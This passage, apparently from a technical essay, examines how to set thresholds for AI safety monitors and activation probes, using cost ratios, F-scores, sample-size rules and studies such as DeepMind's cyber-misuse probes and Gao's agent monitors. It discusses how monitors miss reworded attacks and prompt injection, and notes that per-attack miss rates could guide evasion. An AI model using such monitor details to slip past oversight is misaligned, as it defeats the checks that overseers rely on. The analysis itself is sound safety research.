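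Some users can face a higher error rate than the average over general conversations. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, although all had the same refusal rate on WildChat. Chemists and biologists would therefore face more of the probe's errors than one would expect from the 0.1% figure. A developer could set a second limit for scientific requests, or give more weight to wrongly refusing one.

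The team also took weighted averages of the scores from pairs of classifiers, choosing for each pair the weight that let through the fewest attacks on the test set. Tuning on the test set inflates the reported result, though probably only slightly here, because each pair had only one weight to tune, the set contained about 7,000 exchanges, and equal weights did nearly as well for the best pair. Tuning on a separate validation set would have avoided this bias.

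#### When a fixed rate makes sense

A fixed rate is easiest to defend when the developer can state a limit on false refusals but can't quantify the harm from missed requests. Nobody knows the expected harm from missing one request about nerve agents, but a product team may know that users start to leave when refusals pass some level. The sensible policy is then to catch as much harm as possible within that limit. The implied R still describes the tradeoff the limit imposes. If R is 85, keeping to the limit means letting a harmful request through whenever catching it would add more than 85 false refusals. Someone who finds that unacceptable for nerve agents has a reason to ask for a higher limit.

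Limited staff time is another good reason to base a threshold on something other than error costs. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (2026) distinguishes thresholds chosen from a model's error rates and costs from thresholds chosen to match the available capacity. If a team can review 200 alarms a day and the service receives a million requests a day, the safeguard can flag about 0.02% of them. The developer should then fix the number of alarms rather than the false positive rate, because at a fixed rate the number of alarms doubles when traffic doubles.

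Researchers also fix the FPR to make comparisons fair. Otherwise, one monitor may catch more harmful prompts than another only because its threshold is lower. Mishra and colleagues set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged exactly as many harmless prompts as the model itself refused. At that rate, the best type of reading caught 44% of harmful prompts, while the model refused 32%. This method is useful for comparison, but choosing a threshold this way would copy whatever trade-off the model happened to learn in training.

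A limit on false alarms should apply to whatever the safeguard interrupts, whether that is a single call to the model or a whole episode. Raghav (2026), in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, trained a probe to predict when an AI agent is about to reveal a secret under pressure from another agent. A threshold meant to flag 5% of harmless calls caught 82% of the calls that leaked a secret. But each episode in the test data contained about 20 scored calls, so stopping at the first alarm would have ended most harmless episodes.

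### The best score on a test set

Many papers choose the threshold with the highest F1, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are genuine) with recall (another name for the TPR). The general version, F-beta, lets the researcher favour one or the other:

F_β = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall).

F1 has β = 1, and a smaller β gives precision more weight. The formula never mentions costs, but the implied ratio is easy to find. Written with counts, it becomes

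F_β = (1 + β²) × TP / (TP + FP + β² × number of harmful cases).

Flagging one more case, with probability p of being harmful, adds (1 + β²) × p to the top of the fraction on average and exactly 1 to the bottom. This raises the score only if (1 + β²) × p is greater than F_β. The threshold probability is therefore F_β/(1 + β²), and

R = (1 + β²)/F_β − 1.

Choosing the threshold that maximizes F1 implies an R of 1 for a perfect probe and an R of 19 for a probe whose best F1 is 0.1. This treats missed harms as more costly relative to false alarms when the probe is worse, which makes little sense.

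This R applies to the mix of cases in the test set, and a different mix can lead to a completely different choice of threshold. The table gives the invented probe's F1 on two sets of requests.

| FPR | TPR | F1, half the requests harmful | F1, 1 in 10,000 harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 50% | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| 0.1% | 80% | 0.89 | 0.14 |
| 1% | 95% | 0.97 | 0.02 |

On the balanced set, F1 is highest at an FPR of 1%, which is the right setting only if R is above 600. On real traffic, F1 is highest at an FPR of 0.01%, which is right only if R is below 30. The probe and the rule are the same in both cases, so the researcher's decision about how many harmful examples to collect determined the threshold.

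Goren, Katz and Wolf (2025), in *AlignTree*, chose thresholds this way for a classifier that reads activations and blocks harmful prompts. They set β to 0.2 to avoid excessive refusals, then took the threshold with the highest score on validation data. For one Qwen model, that threshold was 0.88. Suppose its score was 0.95. The threshold then treats a missed harm as only about a tenth as bad as a false refusal on the validation data, though if half of those prompts were harmful, it implies an R of about 950 in the invented service, which is quite reasonable for serious misuse. So 0.2 may have been a good choice, but the method doesn't ensure that.

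Researchers sometimes pass over the threshold with the best score because the score doesn't fully capture what they want. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) describes a monitor that predicts how often a model will give misaligned answers after further training. An alarm threshold of 5% had the highest F0.5, at 93.6%, but the researchers chose 6%, which scored 93.4%, because it had a lower miss rate. The two scores are also hard to compare, because the threshold defines which models count as dangerous, so moving it from 5% to 6% changed the correct answers as well as the alarms.

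#### Youden's index and accuracy

*Parametric ROC Analysis and Optimal Cutoff Selection* (2026) calls the Youden index the most widely used way to pick a threshold from a ROC curve. Using it implies an R of (1 − π)/π, as an earlier section explained. On a test set that is half harmful, the Youden threshold is also the most accurate one, because accuracy there is the average of the TPR and one minus the FPR. Reporting a probe's best accuracy on such a set therefore means using the Youden threshold and choosing it with the test labels.

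The Youden threshold can flag less than a threshold set by a fixed limit on false positives. *Steer-to-Detect* (2026) compared it with a 1% limit for a detector of AI-written text that reads a model's hidden states. For text from some generators, the Youden threshold was stricter than the 1% limit required and caught less. This happens because a very good detector finds nearly all positives well before its FPR reaches 1%, after which each extra percentage point of false positives adds less than one percentage point of detections.

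*RefusalBench* (2026) used the same index to measure how well AI models distinguish ordinary from dual-use biology prompts. Kimi K2.6 refused 94.6% of all prompts but scored only 0.038, because it refused harmless prompts almost as often as dual-use ones. The index was useful here because the refusal rate alone would have made the model look very safe. But Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.234, down from 0.667 for Opus 4.6, entirely because it refused more harmless prompts. Whether that made it a worse model depends on R. Anthropic's broad biology classifier for Fable 5 would probably have scored badly too, and the company had reasons for launching with it anyway.

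#### Adding a limit

Some developers combine a test score with a limit on false positives. *Gate AI* (2026), a paper from a security software vendor, picks the threshold with the highest F1 among those with an FPR of at most 1%. It justifies the limit by alert fatigue: operators report that users start to ignore or bypass a detector above that rate. This is better than using F1 alone because it takes into account evidence about how people respond to false alarms. But fatigue presumably depends on how many alarms someone sees in a day, and at a 1% FPR the invented service would produce about 10,000 false alarms a day.

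*Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) chose thresholds by macro-F1, the average of the F1 for harmful cases and the F1 for harmless ones, and also reported the TPR at several low FPRs. The models that ranked prompts best did not always have the highest TPR at those FPRs. Reporting both measures at least lets readers find the figures that suit how they weigh misses against false alarms.

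The least informative rule is to aim for high detection and "low" over-refusal without saying how low. *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing* (2026) fixed a threshold at 2.0 and used this rule to tune a second setting on validation data, choosing values from 0.4 to 0.7 across models. These choices may be sensible, but someone applying the same rule to a new model could reach a quite different result.

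F1 and similar scores work well for research comparisons because they need no estimate of harm and give every method in a paper the same target. F1 also ignores the many harmless requests that a monitor correctly leaves alone, so a monitor can't score well by never acting. These advantages don't help much in choosing a threshold for a product, where the mix of requests and the costs are different.

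### The weights behind Google DeepMind's probes

In their paper on Gemini's cyber-misuse probes, Kramár and colleagues come closest to stating how much each kind of error matters. They chose the threshold that minimised a weighted average of error rates, with weights of 50 for false positives on ordinary prompts, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false positives on "hard negatives", which are harmless security questions that look like attacks.

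With only ordinary prompts and attacks, the rule minimises 5 × FNR + 50 × FPR. The average loss per request, from the earlier formula, is π × R × FNR + (1 − π) × FPR. Both have their minimum at the same threshold if the weights are in the same proportion, so

π × R / (1 − π) = 5/50, which gives R = 0.1 × (1 − π)/π.

When one request in 10,000 is an attack, R is about 1,000. The rule gives missed attacks a tenth of the weight of false positives, but attacks are so rare that each missed one counts as much as about 1,000 false positives.

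Weights on error rates always include an assumption about prevalence. If attacks are ten times as common as assumed, the same weights imply an R of only 100, and if they are ten times rarer, an R of 10,000. A developer who keeps the weights fixed as attacks become rarer gradually treats each attack as more serious.

#### The missing security questions

A weight of 2 for hard negatives can reflect their rarity rather than a judgment that refusing a security professional hardly matters. If both kinds of refusal are equally bad, weights of 50 for ordinary requests and 2 for hard negatives are right when hard negatives make up about 4% of harmless traffic. If they make up only 1%, the weights imply that refusing one is about four times as bad as refusing an ordinary request.

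However, the weight of 2 had no effect on the choice of threshold. The paper lists validation data, which was used to set the threshold, only for ordinary prompts and short attacks. Hard negatives appear only in the training and test data. The ordinary validation prompts also excluded coding, while the ordinary test prompts were all coding prompts.

Kramár and colleagues deliberately used different kinds of data for validation and testing, so that the test would show how well a threshold works on unfamiliar prompts. This makes the results more trustworthy, but it also means they set the threshold without hard negatives, the harmless prompts that a cyber-misuse probe is most likely to flag by mistake. The probe they selected for further experiments flagged 6.71% of short hard negatives and 11.48% of longer ones, compared with 0.7% of ordinary short prompts.

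#### Two settings compared

The team originally gave missed attacks a weight of 1, then raised it to 5 after seeing what they called "extremely high false negative rates". An appendix reports the results with the original weights, so the table can compare the two settings in the invented service. It uses the selected probe design's error rates on ordinary prompts and short attacks.

| | First weights | Final weights |
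|---|---|---|
| Weight on missed attacks | 1 | 5 |
| Implied R | about 200 | about 1,000 |
| FPR | 0.21% | 0.7% |
| FNR | 16.71% | 8.58% |
| Harmless requests stopped a day | about 2,100 | about 7,000 |
| Harmful requests caught a day | 83.3 | 91.4 |
| Net benefit per million at R = 200 | 72.8 | 56.4 |
| Net benefit per million at R = 1,000 | 81.2 | 84.4 |

Each setting has a higher net benefit than the other at the cost ratio R implied by its own weights. The final setting stops about 4,900 more harmless requests a day and catches 8.13 more harmful ones, so it is better when R exceeds about 603. Blocking every request is better still only when R exceeds about 116,000. At R = 1,000, the final setting's net benefit is higher by the equivalent of 3.2 catches per million requests, a fairly modest improvement, but at R = 200 it is lower by 16.4.

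The two columns may describe different versions of the same probe design. For each design, the team trained 100 versions from different random starting points (seeds) and kept the one with the lowest weighted error on the validation data, so changing the error weights could have changed the chosen seed as well as the threshold. All four false positive rates rose and all five miss rates fell, as expected when lowering a single probe's threshold, but this doesn't rule out a change of seed.

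The figure of 603 also depends on which requests arrive. If 4% of harmless requests are like the short hard negatives, where the FPR rose from 2.01% to 6.71%, the final setting is better only above an R of about 810, which leaves little margin below the 1,000 implied by the weights. The threshold is lower if attackers reword their requests to get past the probe. On a set of such attacks, the miss rate fell from 69.61% to 42.46%, so the final setting would catch 27 more of every 100. With ordinary harmless traffic, it would then be better above an R of about 180.

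The weights affect the choice of monitor as well as the threshold. Under the first weights, the selected probe design had a test error of 0.88%, compared with 1.32% for Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a classifier. Under the final weights, Flash had the lower error, at 2.04% compared with 2.64% for the probe.

#### Is it wrong to change the weights?

People often don't know how much they mind a miss until they see how many there are, so raising a weight after seeing the results can be reasonable, even if it looks like changing the standard to get a better result. The team changed the weight once and published both sets of results. The change would have been a problem if they had tried many weights and reported only the most flattering results.

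The larger R would have been easier to defend if the team had said what had changed. High miss rates alone don't justify it, since the original weights might still be right for a difficult task. Perhaps attacks do more damage than the team first assumed, or false refusals do less. An outsider could dispute either claim.

This method's main strength is that it produces a steady trade-off. The team also tried strict limits on the false positive rate but found them confusing, because a tiny change in error rates could put a probe over the limit. The method's main weakness is that its weights combine costs with prevalence, so a reader has to separate the two.

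The probes that Google runs in production need not use the same threshold as the ones in the paper.

Developers can write the same rule more clearly by stating the cost ratio itself. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026) does this for a filter that keeps poisoned documents out of an AI system's search results. It calls the ratio of the cost of a miss to the cost of a false block a "governance input" for the organisation to decide, and tries values of 1, 5, 10 and 20. It then has to assume that the filter's scores are calibrated at the prevalence of poisoned documents where the filter runs, and reports that this assumption fails. Stating the ratio doesn't fix the calibration, but it lets people debate the costs without first working them out from a set of weights.

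### What developers should publish

Outsiders can check a threshold if they know what the developer was trying to achieve and what would have happened at other settings.

| What to publish | How outsiders can use it |
|---|---|
| The cost ratio or range for each kind of harm, and who chose it | Decide whether they would accept it |
| The estimated prevalence, and how the developer measured it | Convert weights or a fixed FPR into a cost ratio |
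| Both error rates, with the number of cases, at the chosen threshold and at one on each side | Find the range of cost ratios for which the choice is right |
| False positive rates for scientists, security staff and others whose work resembles misuse | See who bears the errors |
| What counts as one case, and what happens after an alarm | Work out how often the safeguard interrupts a person or task |
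| The data used to choose the threshold and other settings, and any earlier choices | Judge whether the reported results are too optimistic |

Results from neighbouring thresholds are especially useful because they narrow the range of R that a developer's choice implies. Kramár and colleagues' results for the final setting alone show only that it beats having no safeguard when R is above about 77 and beats blocking everything when R is below about 116,000. Almost any view of cyber-misuse fits in that range. Adding their results from the first weights raises the lower limit to 603, which is high enough that people could disagree about whether R exceeds it. Results from a threshold that flags more than the final one would reduce the upper limit.

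Developers can also commit to a requirement before they see the results. Gao decided in advance that a monitor for AI agents should catch at least 80% of harmful cases at FPR limits of 5% and 10%. On one dataset, a monitor with an AUROC of 0.957 caught 64% at the 5% limit and 74% at the 10% limit. On another, a threshold set for a 10% FPR caught 81%, but its actual FPR was 11.4%. Without the commitment, a developer might have accepted that result. A requirement fixed in advance can still be a bad one, so developers should explain how they weighed missed harmful cases against false alarms when they chose it.

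Some of these details would help attackers more than others. A probe's cut-off is of little use to someone who can't see its scores, and Gate AI's vendor publishes its threshold so that others can audit it. Overall error rates also reveal little about how to get past a monitor. Miss rates for particular kinds of attack are more sensitive, because an attacker could use them to choose which kind to try first. A developer could give those miss rates to an independent evaluator and publish the rest.

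## How much test data a threshold needs

The right threshold for a monitor depends on the few harmless requests with the highest scores. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, a test set of 1,000 harmless requests contains only about one that scores above the threshold, and the other 999 give little information about where the threshold should be.

A test with no false alarms can also make a probe look better than it is. The probes in *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) raised no alarms on 250 harmless prompts from XSTest that resemble dangerous ones. A probe with a true FPR of 1.2% would raise no alarms on that many prompts about one time in 20. In the invented service with a million requests a day, that probe would stop about 12,000 harmless ones.

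### The smallest usable sample

Suppose a developer wants an FPR of at most α. Let c be the score that exactly a share α of all harmless cases exceed. The developer doesn't know c, but any threshold at or above it keeps the FPR within the limit.

The most cautious choice based on n harmless test cases is to use their highest score as the threshold. This threshold is too low only if all n cases score below c. Each case does so with probability 1 − α, so for independent cases the chance is (1 − α)ⁿ. Keeping that chance to at most δ requires

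n ≥ log(δ) / log(1 − α).

The table gives the minimum for δ = 5%, or 95% confidence.

| FPR limit | Independent harmless cases needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.05% | 5,990 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

The minimum number of test examples is roughly three divided by the error-rate limit. The developer can't reuse the probe's training examples for this test, because a probe usually separates those better than new cases.

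A busy service can easily collect 30,000 requests, but a few will be harmful, and those tend to have the highest scores. In a random sample of 100,000 requests from the invented service, about 108 would score above the threshold for an FPR of 0.1%, eight of them harmful. Reviewers therefore need to check only the requests with the top few hundred scores and remove any harmful ones.

The same formula applies to a limit on missed harms, for which data are much scarcer. Testing whether a safeguard catches at least 95% of harmful biology requests requires at least 59 independent harmful examples. With exactly 59, the threshold must be low enough to catch all of them.

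### Choosing a threshold by rank

With more than the minimum number of cases, the developer can lower the threshold and catch more harm. The order-statistic rule sorts the harmless scores and uses the r-th highest as the threshold, acting only on scores strictly above it. The FPR exceeds α only if fewer than r of the n scores lie above c, which has probability

Σ C(n, j) × αʲ × (1 − α)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed over j from 0 to r − 1,

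where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j cases out of n. The developer uses the largest r that keeps this probability at or below δ.

The next table applies the rule to an FPR limit of 0.1%. The last column uses the middle bell-curve probe from the previous section, which catches 82% of harmful requests at an FPR of exactly 0.1%.

| Harmless test cases | Cases allowed above the threshold | Average true FPR | TPR at that FPR |
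|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.033% | 72% |
| 10,000 | 4 | 0.050% | 76% |
| 100,000 | 83 | 0.084% | 80% |

A developer with fewer harmless test cases has to use a stricter threshold, so the monitor misses more harmful requests. With 3,000 cases instead of 100,000, it misses on average eight more of every 100.

The idea comes from the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, whose approach to hypothesis testing limits one kind of error and then makes the other as rare as possible. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, turned it into a rule for any classifier that produces scores. They also showed why an observed error rate of 5% isn't enough. In 1,000 simulated datasets of 1,000 cases each, they chose the lowest threshold with an observed FPR of at most 5%, and about half of these thresholds had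 a true FPR above 5%. Cross-validation did no better. The order-statistic rule stayed within the limit at least 95% of the time. (The paper prints two of its other minimum sample sizes the wrong way round. A 10% limit at 95% confidence needs 29 cases, and a 5% limit at 90% confidence needs 45.)

### Limiting the average

Conformal risk control needs fewer cases but makes a weaker promise. In the version for false alarms, the method of Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, picks the lowest threshold at which

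(false alarms among the n harmless cases + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The extra 1 allows for the possibility that the next harmless case will be a false alarm. The method needs only 1/α − 1 harmless cases, or 19 for a 5% limit and 999 for 0.1%. But it limits only the average FPR over all the samples the developer might have drawn, so the FPR from the one sample they have can exceed the limit. Angelopoulos and colleagues used the method to set a 10% limit on how much of each growth an image model missed in pictures of the gut. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the miss rate averaged 9.87% with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so a miss rate of 11% in a single split was not unusual.

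The method also works for losses that vary in size, as long as they have an upper limit and never rise as the system becomes more cautious. A developer could assign a loss of 0.01 to refusing a one-line question and a loss of 1 to interrupting a day's work, then limit the average loss per harmless request.

The total cost of errors does not meet this condition, because raising the threshold reduces false refusals but increases missed harms. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that for such losses the original method can exceed its limit by almost any amount. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) adds an allowance that depends on how much a single case can affect the result. With 10,000 cases and 101 possible thresholds, its general formula allows the average loss to exceed the limit by 2.5% of the largest possible loss. This guarantee would be useless for the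 invented service with R = 1,000, where the average loss per request at the best setting is only about 0.0015% of the largest loss. A developer who wants the lowest total cost should maximize net benefit directly.

*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) compared two limits on false alarms for monitors that watch a model's answer as it appears, one that holds on average and one that holds with high confidence. The average limit allowed a looser threshold, which caught more failures, but the quality of the monitor's score mattered more than the choice of limit. With false alarms limited to about 30%, monitors using a separate checking model caught over 90% of wrong answers to maths problems, while those using the answering model's own confidence caught about half. None of these monitors read activations, but the choice of threshold rule can't make up for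 an activation probe that ranks cases badly either.

### Steps and tasks

Before counting test cases, the developer has to decide whether a case is one step or a whole task. If one alarm stops a whole task, an FPR of 5% per step becomes about 40% per task over ten independent steps, as an earlier example showed. If the steps aren't independent, the chance of stopping a harmless task can be anywhere from 5%, when the same tasks set off alarms at every step, to 50%, when no task sets off more than one. The developer therefore can't work out the FPR per task from the FPR per step alone.

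Gao avoids this problem by taking the highest score in each harmless task and applying the order-statistic rule to those scores. Each task then counts as one case, however many steps it has.

The cost ratio R must use the same unit as the error rates. Suppose the hypothetical service handles a million ten-step tasks a day instead of single requests, and 100 of the tasks are harmful. With an FPR of 0.1% per step, the monitor would stop about 10,000 harmless tasks a day if steps are independent, compared with about 1,000 if the FPR were 0.1% per task. If missing one harmful task is as bad as stopping 100 harmless ones (R = 100), those 10,000 false alarms cancel almost all of the monitor's benefit, even if it catches every harmful task.

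Counting steps also makes a test set look larger than it is. One of Gao's test sets had 2,237 scored steps but only 28 independent harmless task templates. Ten thousand nearly identical requests from one user's script may provide little more information than one.

### Gao's test of four monitors

In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao applied these rules to four prediction tasks.

| Dataset | What the monitor predicts | One case | Harmless cases used to set the threshold |
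|---|---|---|---|
| Models Under Pressure | Whether a conversation is high-stakes | One conversation | 69 |
| LASR | Whether Llama 3.2 3B will refuse a request | One request | 372 |
| AgentDojo | Whether an agent will follow malicious instructions hidden in a tool's output | Up to ten attempts at one task | 100 |
| ST-WebAgentBench | Whether a web agent will fail a task | One task template | 23 |

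("Harmless" here means that the predicted event did not happen.)

For each task, Gao compared a monitor that used text and other visible information, one that used activations, and one that combined them. Gao chose thresholds intended to keep the false positive rate below 5% or 10% with 95% confidence, and locked them before running the tests. Gao also fixed the protocols for the two agent studies in advance, but the other two studies used benchmarks whose results Gao had already seen.

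These are the results for the combined monitors.

| Dataset | AUROC | Caught at 5% limit | Actual FPR | Caught at 10% limit | Actual FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models Under Pressure | 0.957 | 64% | 0.7% | 74% | 2.3% |
| LASR | 0.935 | 72% | 2.4% | 78% | 9.1% |
| AgentDojo | 0.799 | 3% | 0% | 58% | 20.0% |
| ST-WebAgentBench | 0.871 | No threshold | – | No threshold | – |

None of the monitors reached the 80% detection rate that Gao had required at both limits, but the reasons differed by dataset. Models Under Pressure had only 69 harmless scores, so the 5% threshold had to be set at the highest one. This turned out to be much stricter than necessary, and more harmless data would probably have allowed a lower threshold and more detections. More data would have helped less on LASR. Even without the safety margin for sampling error, the activation monitor caught only 75% at a nominal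 5% FPR, because too many harmful and harmless requests had similar scores.

On AgentDojo, thresholds meant to allow at most 10% false alarms produced nearly twice as many. The activation monitor flagged 14 of 75 harmless cases, or 18.7%. Gao calculated that a result at least this bad would occur only 0.17% of the time if the test cases came from the same distribution as the cases used to set the threshold. The distribution had probably changed, in which case the guarantee no longer applied.

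The secondary monitor described earlier, which had an AUROC of 0.92 but caught none of 38 harmful cases at the 5% limit, also came from AgentDojo. It averaged activations over the whole request, and it caught four cases at the 10% limit. The AUROC and the detection rate are not quite comparable, because the AUROC is based on ranking individual attempts while the detection rate counts groups of up to ten. Still, when a monitor catches none of 38 cases, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate extends only to about 9%.

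Certifying a false positive rate limit of even 10% requires 29 harmless cases, and Gao had only 23 on ST-WebAgentBench. The monitor therefore never raised an alarm, and Gao did not count the resulting false positive rate of zero as a success.

In the study, adding activations to the text monitor raised detection at the 5% limit from 38% to 64% on Models Under Pressure and from 61% to 72% on LASR.

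Gao's results also don't show whether any of these monitors is worth using, because Gao did not measure the cost of reviewing or blocking cases, or the benefit of intervening. In the invented service, a monitor that caught 64% of harmful requests at a false positive rate of 0.7% would be better than no safeguard if R were above roughly 100. The required detection rate of 80% was not based on costs either. Both agent studies used one layer of one small model, and the AgentDojo study tested only one kind of attack.

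The AgentDojo results also depend on treating ten attempts as one case. When Gao reanalysed the data one attempt at a time, the combined monitor's detection rate at the 10% limit ranged from 0% to 96%, depending on the attempt. The published rates therefore don't apply to an agent that tries each task only once.

### AUROC and detection at low false positive rates

AUROC can hide improvements as well as weaknesses. On Models Under Pressure, adding activations raised detection at the 5% FPR limit by 26 percentage points but raised AUROC only from 0.940 to 0.957. In an exploratory test on LASR, Gao trained a monitor to perform well at FPRs below 10%. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but detection at the 10% limit rose from 78% to 81%, with fewer false alarms. This kind of training is not a reliable fix, however, because detection fell from 72% to 57% in a version trained for the 5% limit.

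*Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2026) reports a similar conflict for spam probes trained on one to ten spam emails and tested on text messages. Pairing the spam with many harmless emails instead of an equal number raised the AUROC by 0.012 but lowered detection at an FPR of 1% by 3.1 percentage points. A developer who compared the two methods by AUROC would choose the one that catches less spam at that FPR.

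At a false positive rate (FPR) of 1%, the best probe McKenzie and colleagues tested caught 43% of high-stakes conversations, and their best language-model classifier caught 55%. They concluded that neither would be good enough on its own if false positives directly affected users. At FPRs of 20–40%, the probes caught substantially more and could be useful as a first filter. On data from the same benchmark, Gao's activation monitor caught 50% at an actual FPR of 1.0%.

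Even some of these estimates rest on few cases. One of the six test sets that McKenzie and colleagues used has only 86 medical dialogues, 43 of them low-stakes. A single false positive among those 43 gives a false positive rate of about 2.3%, so a threshold can meet a 1% limit on this set only if it produces no false positives.

Some later results are no better. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) tested probes that detect a model's mistakes in calling tools, such as passing a tool the wrong value. For models with 70 billion parameters, catching 90% of the mistakes meant flagging about 34% of correct calls on average. But the best cyber-misuse probe of Kramár and colleagues caught about 90% of short attacks at an FPR of only 0.1%. A developer therefore has to measure detection for the intended task, at the FPR the product will use.

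### Uncertainty in net benefit

Net benefit is an estimate because it is calculated from estimated error rates. Suppose the developer of the invented service tests the 0.1% setting on 500 harmful and 10,000 harmless requests. The monitor catches 400 of the harmful requests and raises ten false alarms. At R = 100, the estimated net benefit is 70 per million requests, with a 95% confidence interval of about 63 to 77 if the prevalence is known exactly. Most of this uncertainty comes from the harmless requests, even though there are 20 times as many, because the FPR estimate depends on only ten false alarms.

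Researchers often calculate such intervals with a bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the test cases and recalculates net benefit each time. The bootstrap fails when very few cases score above the threshold. In *Bayesian Decision Curve Analysis with bayesDCA*, Cruz and Korthauer (2023) simulated a weak model for a disease affecting 1% of patients. At a threshold probability of 75%, the 95% intervals almost never contained the true net benefit. The same problem arises when a monitor raises no false alarms in testing, because every bootstrap sample will also have none and the FPR will appear to be exactly zero.

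#### Should the interval affect the decision?

Medical researchers often treat a wide confidence interval as a reason for caution. *Routine Blood Indicators Combined With Sleep Questionnaires* compares six models for identifying cognitive impairment in Parkinson's disease and advises caution about the best model's apparent advantage, because its confidence band overlaps the other models' curves.

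Vickers and colleagues argued in 2023 that confidence intervals should not determine which model doctors use. They imagine a statistician who can take either of two buses to catch a train. One bus arrives on time 70% of the time and the other 67%. The difference isn't statistically significant, but the statistician has to take one and should take the one with the better record.

In one medical example, a hypothetical prostate cancer model is tested on 600 men. At a threshold probability of 10%, using the model is equivalent to sparing nine men in every 100 a biopsy without missing any more cancers. Its advantage over giving everyone a biopsy is not quite statistically significant. A study would need four or five times as many men to have a reasonable chance of showing significance at that threshold, and about 12,000 men at a threshold of 7.5%. If doctors waited for such a study, many more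 men would have unnecessary biopsies.

Cruz and Korthauer don't take a side, but they explain why someone might wait before replacing an established practice. The change can be expensive, and the harm may be irreversible if the new practice turns out to be worse. Other researchers cited by Vickers and colleagues think intervals matter most when the current policy is to treat nobody, which is like running a service with no safeguard.

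Vickers and colleagues have the better argument for most threshold changes, because a developer can reverse the change the next day, and keeping the old threshold is also a decision with uncertain results. Waiting for more data is more reasonable before an expensive or irreversible change.

The same argument counts against using the order-statistic rule by default. By design, the rule sets a higher threshold than the best estimate, and the extra missed harms may outweigh the false refusals it prevents. The rule makes sense for a developer who has promised users or a regulator that the FPR will stay below a limit. A developer who only wants the lowest expected cost should use the threshold with the highest estimated net benefit.

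#### The Bayesian alternative

A Bayesian analysis gives the probability that each option is best. Cruz and Korthauer start with prior distributions for the prevalence, the TPR and the true negative rate (one minus the FPR), then update them using the test results. They draw thousands of plausible combinations of the three rates and calculate each option's net benefit for every combination. If an option beats every alternative in 80% of the draws, it has an 80% probability of being best. The prevalence can come from a separate audit, with its uncertainty included.

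They applied this to ADNEX, a model that predicts ovarian cancer, using data on 2,403 patients. At a threshold probability of 6%, the net benefit intervals for ADNEX and for treating everyone overlapped. But both net benefits depend on how many patients in the sample have cancer, so they rise and fall together, and their difference was much more certain. ADNEX had a probability above 99.9% of being better. At a threshold of 41%, it had only a 74% probability of beating a hypothetical existing test. Vickers and colleagues would still recommend ADNEX there, but a more cautious hospital might wait for more data.

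A developer can use the same calculation to decide whether more data would be worth the cost. In the invented service with R = 1,000, an FPR of 1% is better than 0.1% if more than 60 requests per million are harmful. Suppose an audit of 100,000 requests found ten harmful ones, and the error rates are known exactly. With a flat prior, the 1% setting has about a 96% probability of being better. Learning the exact prevalence would increase net benefit by an average of 0.05 catches a day, or about 19 a year. If each false refusal costs $5, that gain is worth about $95,000 a year, so the developer should pay no more than that for a better audit to settle this choice.

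The prior can have a large effect when the test set is small. The flat prior that Cruz and Korthauer use by default treats an FPR near 50% as being as likely as one near 0.1%. With this prior, the posterior mean of the FPR is still about 0.1% after 1,000 harmless cases with no false alarms. That is about 1,000 false alarms per million requests, which at R = 100 offset the benefit of ten catches. A developer who has tested similar probes should use those results to choose a more realistic prior.

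### Testing the chosen threshold on new data

If a developer picks the threshold that scores best on a set of cases and reports that score, the monitor will look better than it is, because the threshold may score well partly by chance on those cases. For example, a threshold set at the highest of 100 harmless scores has an observed FPR of zero. But a new harmless request has a 1 in 101 chance of scoring higher than all of them, so the expected FPR is about 1%, or about 10,000 false refusals a day in the invented service.

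The exaggeration grows with the number of options compared. Suppose ten monitors all have a true net benefit of 70, and each estimate has a standard error of 3.6, as in the earlier example. If the errors are independent, the best of the ten will appear to have a net benefit of about 76. Monitors tested on the same cases tend to make similar errors, which reduces the exaggeration, but a developer may compare hundreds of combinations of layers, probe designs and thresholds. *The Entanglement Wall* warns that the results of a supplementary analysis may be too optimistic for new data, because the researchers chose the probes after seeing how well they ranked the target cases.

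The usual solution, which Kramár and colleagues followed, is to train the probe on one set of cases, choose the threshold on a second and report results from a third.

Setting aside a validation set is harder when harmful examples are scarce. Tyagi and Heimersheim did not use one in their main experiments, reasoning that a developer with only a handful of harmful examples couldn't spare any. Choosing a threshold to meet a limit on the false positive rate requires only harmless examples, so the developer can save the harmful ones for training and the final test. Cross-validation can also help, as long as the developer chooses the threshold in each round without using the examples held back for testing.

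The final test still needs enough harmful cases to measure the TPR. Gao's activation monitor caught 20 of 38 harmful AgentDojo cases at the 10% limit, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 36% to 69% for its TPR. Narrowing the interval to about five percentage points on either side of the estimate would take nearly 400 independent harmful cases.

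## Setting two thresholds when doubtful cases go to a second check

A monitor with one threshold has to allow or block every request, even when the score leaves doubt. A cascade can send doubtful requests to a second check, but it needs two thresholds. It allows requests that score below the lower threshold, blocks those above the upper one, and sends the rest to the second check.

These two thresholds match the limits for ordering a further medical test in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*. Pauker and Kassirer called the lower one the testing threshold and the upper one the test-treatment threshold.

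### Deriving both thresholds from costs

Suppose the second check stops a share s of the harmful requests it sees and a share f of the harmless ones. Each use costs t, which covers computing, staff time and delay. As before, the unit of cost is one false refusal. If a request has probability p of being harmful, the expected losses are:

| Action | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Allow | p × R |
| Send to the second check | t + p × (1 − s) × R + (1 − p) × f |
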